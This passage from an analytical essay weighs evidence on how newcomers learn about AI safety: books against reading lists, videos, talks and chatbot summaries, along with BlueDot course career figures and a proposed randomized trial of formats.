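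Copyright prevented Lens from putting the book's text on its platform, so participants had to read it elsewhere and then return to the exercises. The Atlas is easier to combine with other material because its writers planned to release it under an open licence.

The book has an online supplement that readers can reach from the end of each chapter. Lens suspects that barely anyone looks it up, and that people who disagree with the book are especially unlikely to. If this is right, readers are more likely to combine a book with shorter texts when a course includes both.

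### Videos, talks and conversations

Videos are the obvious alternative to reading. Jones reports that videos on BlueDot's March 2024 course received an average rating of 4.5, compared with 4.3 for core resources. One participant said a video had cleared up confusions they had had "for months to years".

The gap is small, and the formats covered different subjects. The participants' comments suggest that at least some videos explained the basics, such as how neural networks work, while much of the most difficult material was in papers. A good video about an easy topic would get a higher rating than a good paper about a hard one, even if people learned equally well from both formats. The comparison also didn't test books directly, since the texts were mostly articles and papers. People who prefer videos to short articles might prefer them even more to a 600-page book, but nobody has measured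 this.

In 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tried to find out which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine-learning researchers. They randomly selected people who had published at three leading conferences and showed them eight items. The 28 researchers rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings produced this order:

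| Rank | Item | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | Introduction and first three posts of a blog series |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | First 48 minutes of a recorded talk |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Essay |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Forum post |
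| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Short essay |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | Talk |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Article |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | First 37 minutes of a recorded talk |

None of the items that Gates and Burns chose was a book, partly because they favored short items. The closest was an essay that Russell wrote five years before *Human Compatible*. Talks ranked second, sixth and last, which suggests that format mattered less than content and audience. The machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field, and many disliked philosophical approaches and arguments that they considered speculative.

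On this evidence, *Superintelligence* would probably do badly with the same audience. It did impress the three people from machine learning who replied on Slack, perhaps because they had chosen to read it, whereas Gates and Burns contacted people who had not asked for an introduction. The same book could put off most people in a random sample and still change the plans of the few who choose to read it.

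The study also measured approval, not influence. In the comments on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention the dangers of AI, so people may have liked them because there was little to object to. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that the field of AI alignment exists. Gates had no record of how much of the talk people watched. Another commenter asked for a larger study comparing readings with podcasts and videos.

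An event at Harvard University in March 2026 came closer to measuring influence. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. The event took about an hour, while reading the book at two minutes a page takes more than eight.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken just before and after a public event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Among those 89, the average estimated probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

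Attendees who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about these arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. The published totals imply that the one person who had heard nothing about the arguments also gave a higher estimate afterward. Among the 32 who already knew a great deal, the average rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

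This study is the best evidence that a newcomer's views can change without a book, but it only measured how 16 people felt immediately after a persuasive talk. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in anonymous responses, and the study didn't measure whether their views lasted. It also had no comparison group that read the book or did something else for an hour.

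Kestin and Soares also did not ask who had read the book. Some attendees may have come because they had read it, and others may have bought it afterwards, since the Harvard Book Store co-hosted the event and advertised it to its mailing list. So some people could have attended instead of reading the book, while others could have discovered it through the event.

Private conversations may also have a lasting effect. In *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% said five or six months after Gates interviewed them that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They may have overstated the effect because the person asking was their interviewer. An interviewer also has to spend time with every researcher, whereas a book can reach more readers without taking more of its author's time.

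### Chatbots as a substitute

A newcomer can now ask a chatbot to explain a book, a paper or the whole subject. There seem to be no published figures on how many newcomers to AI safety do this instead of reading, so the evidence comes from other groups. Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research* reports that undergraduates in the eight-week study by Fu and colleagues, which had only 15 participants, read AI summaries in place of assigned texts.

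In a much larger project, researchers from Wharton and New Mexico State ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people used either a chatbot or ordinary web search to learn about topics such as gardening, health and scams. According to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, the chatbot users learned faster but gained shallower knowledge and fewer concrete facts. Participants then wrote advice on what they had learned, and people who judged it found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less trustworthy.

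This result is a warning against relying on a chatbot's summary of a textbook, but it also raises a doubt about textbooks. The people who learned more had to open several web pages and put the information together themselves. Participants who work through a reading list do roughly the same thing, and the Atlas is meant to spare them that work. Perhaps some of it helps people learn. A textbook chapter has far more detail than a chatbot's summary, though, so its readers wouldn't necessarily have the same problem. Gardening is also easier to piece together from a few websites than AI alignment is.

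Chatbots can also supplement a text and help people keep reading it. Before taking the Lens course, the participant who wrote about it would interrupt independent reading to search LessWrong or ask ChatGPT about an unfamiliar idea. Lens's AI tutor answered such questions on the course platform, which the participant said made it easier to stay focused on the chapter.

### The careers of BlueDot's 2022 participants

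The most impressive figures supporting the view that newcomers can do without books come from BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, which used a fixed list of resources. BlueDot received 450 applications and accepted 342 people. It estimates that 18 of them, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full-time, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

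BlueDot sent a survey in January 2024 and also searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, so the count doesn't depend only on people who replied. It covers everyone BlueDot accepted, including those who dropped out.

Many people on a course without a textbook later worked in the field, but the figures don't show that the course was the cause. Of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety since applying, 85 had already wanted to. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good jobs sooner, but many would probably have entered the field anyway. The other 20, who make up 6% of those accepted, had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would otherwise be doing something else.

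BlueDot could have checked this against the 108 people it turned down. If, say, 20% of them were also working on AI safety two years later, much of the rise would have come from applicants' existing plans and a growing number of jobs. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would still overstate the course's effect, but it would be better than none.

The role of the reading is even less clear. BlueDot says that in 2022 it had "no idea if people were doing the readings". Participants also had discussions and met other people interested in the field, and either could have influenced their careers more than the texts. Some of the 123 may also have become interested because of a book, since many participants had apparently done some reading before they applied. The data would need to include how many of the 123 had never read a book about AI safety to count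 as evidence that newcomers bypass books.

BlueDot Impact's website makes a more recent, vaguer claim that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how it calculated the percentage. She checked 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work, and none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part.

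### A trial that nobody seems to have run

A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested randomly assigning applicants to one programme or another and comparing their progress. Other commenters worried that a lottery for places would be unfair to strong applicants who missed out. An organiser could compare formats by giving half the groups a textbook and the other half a reading list. The fairness objection would be much weaker in that case, because everyone would get a course, but nobody seems to have published such a trial.

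For a fair comparison, the groups would need the same topics, facilitators and reading time. BlueDot's core items on interpretability, for example, take 1 hour 35 minutes, enough time to read about 47 pages of the Atlas at two minutes a page. The textbook groups would therefore read selected sections of the interpretability chapter. A third set of groups could read a shorter extract and two or three of the links in the same time, to test whether the formats work better together.

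Participants would say beforehand which AI safety books they had read. At the end, they could explain an idea in their own words and apply it to a new case, as Lens asks its students to do. Someone who didn't know which group each person had been in would mark the answers. Organisers would also record attendance and how much of the reading people finished.

The trial wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of people finish the reading list and 70% finish the textbook extracts. About 93 people in each format would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures were 50% and 60%, the trial would need nearly 400 in each. Since people in a discussion group affect one another's reading, organisers would have to assign whole groups to a format and recruit somewhat more people.

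Careers would be much harder to compare. To detect a rise from 36% to 41% in the share of participants working on AI safety two years later, organisers would need about 1,500 people in each format. A single BlueDot round of around 200 people could be enough to detect a large difference in reading, but probably not a realistic difference in careers.

ML4Good, the source of the 90% figure, says in a comment on the audit that it will aim to publish data on a comparison group for its next cohort, but this would test the bootcamp rather than its textbook. Lens may be better placed to compare formats because it runs both kinds of course, accepts everyone who signs up and schedules groups automatically. However, it would need more than 180 students to detect even the 20-point difference, and its first trial had 20.
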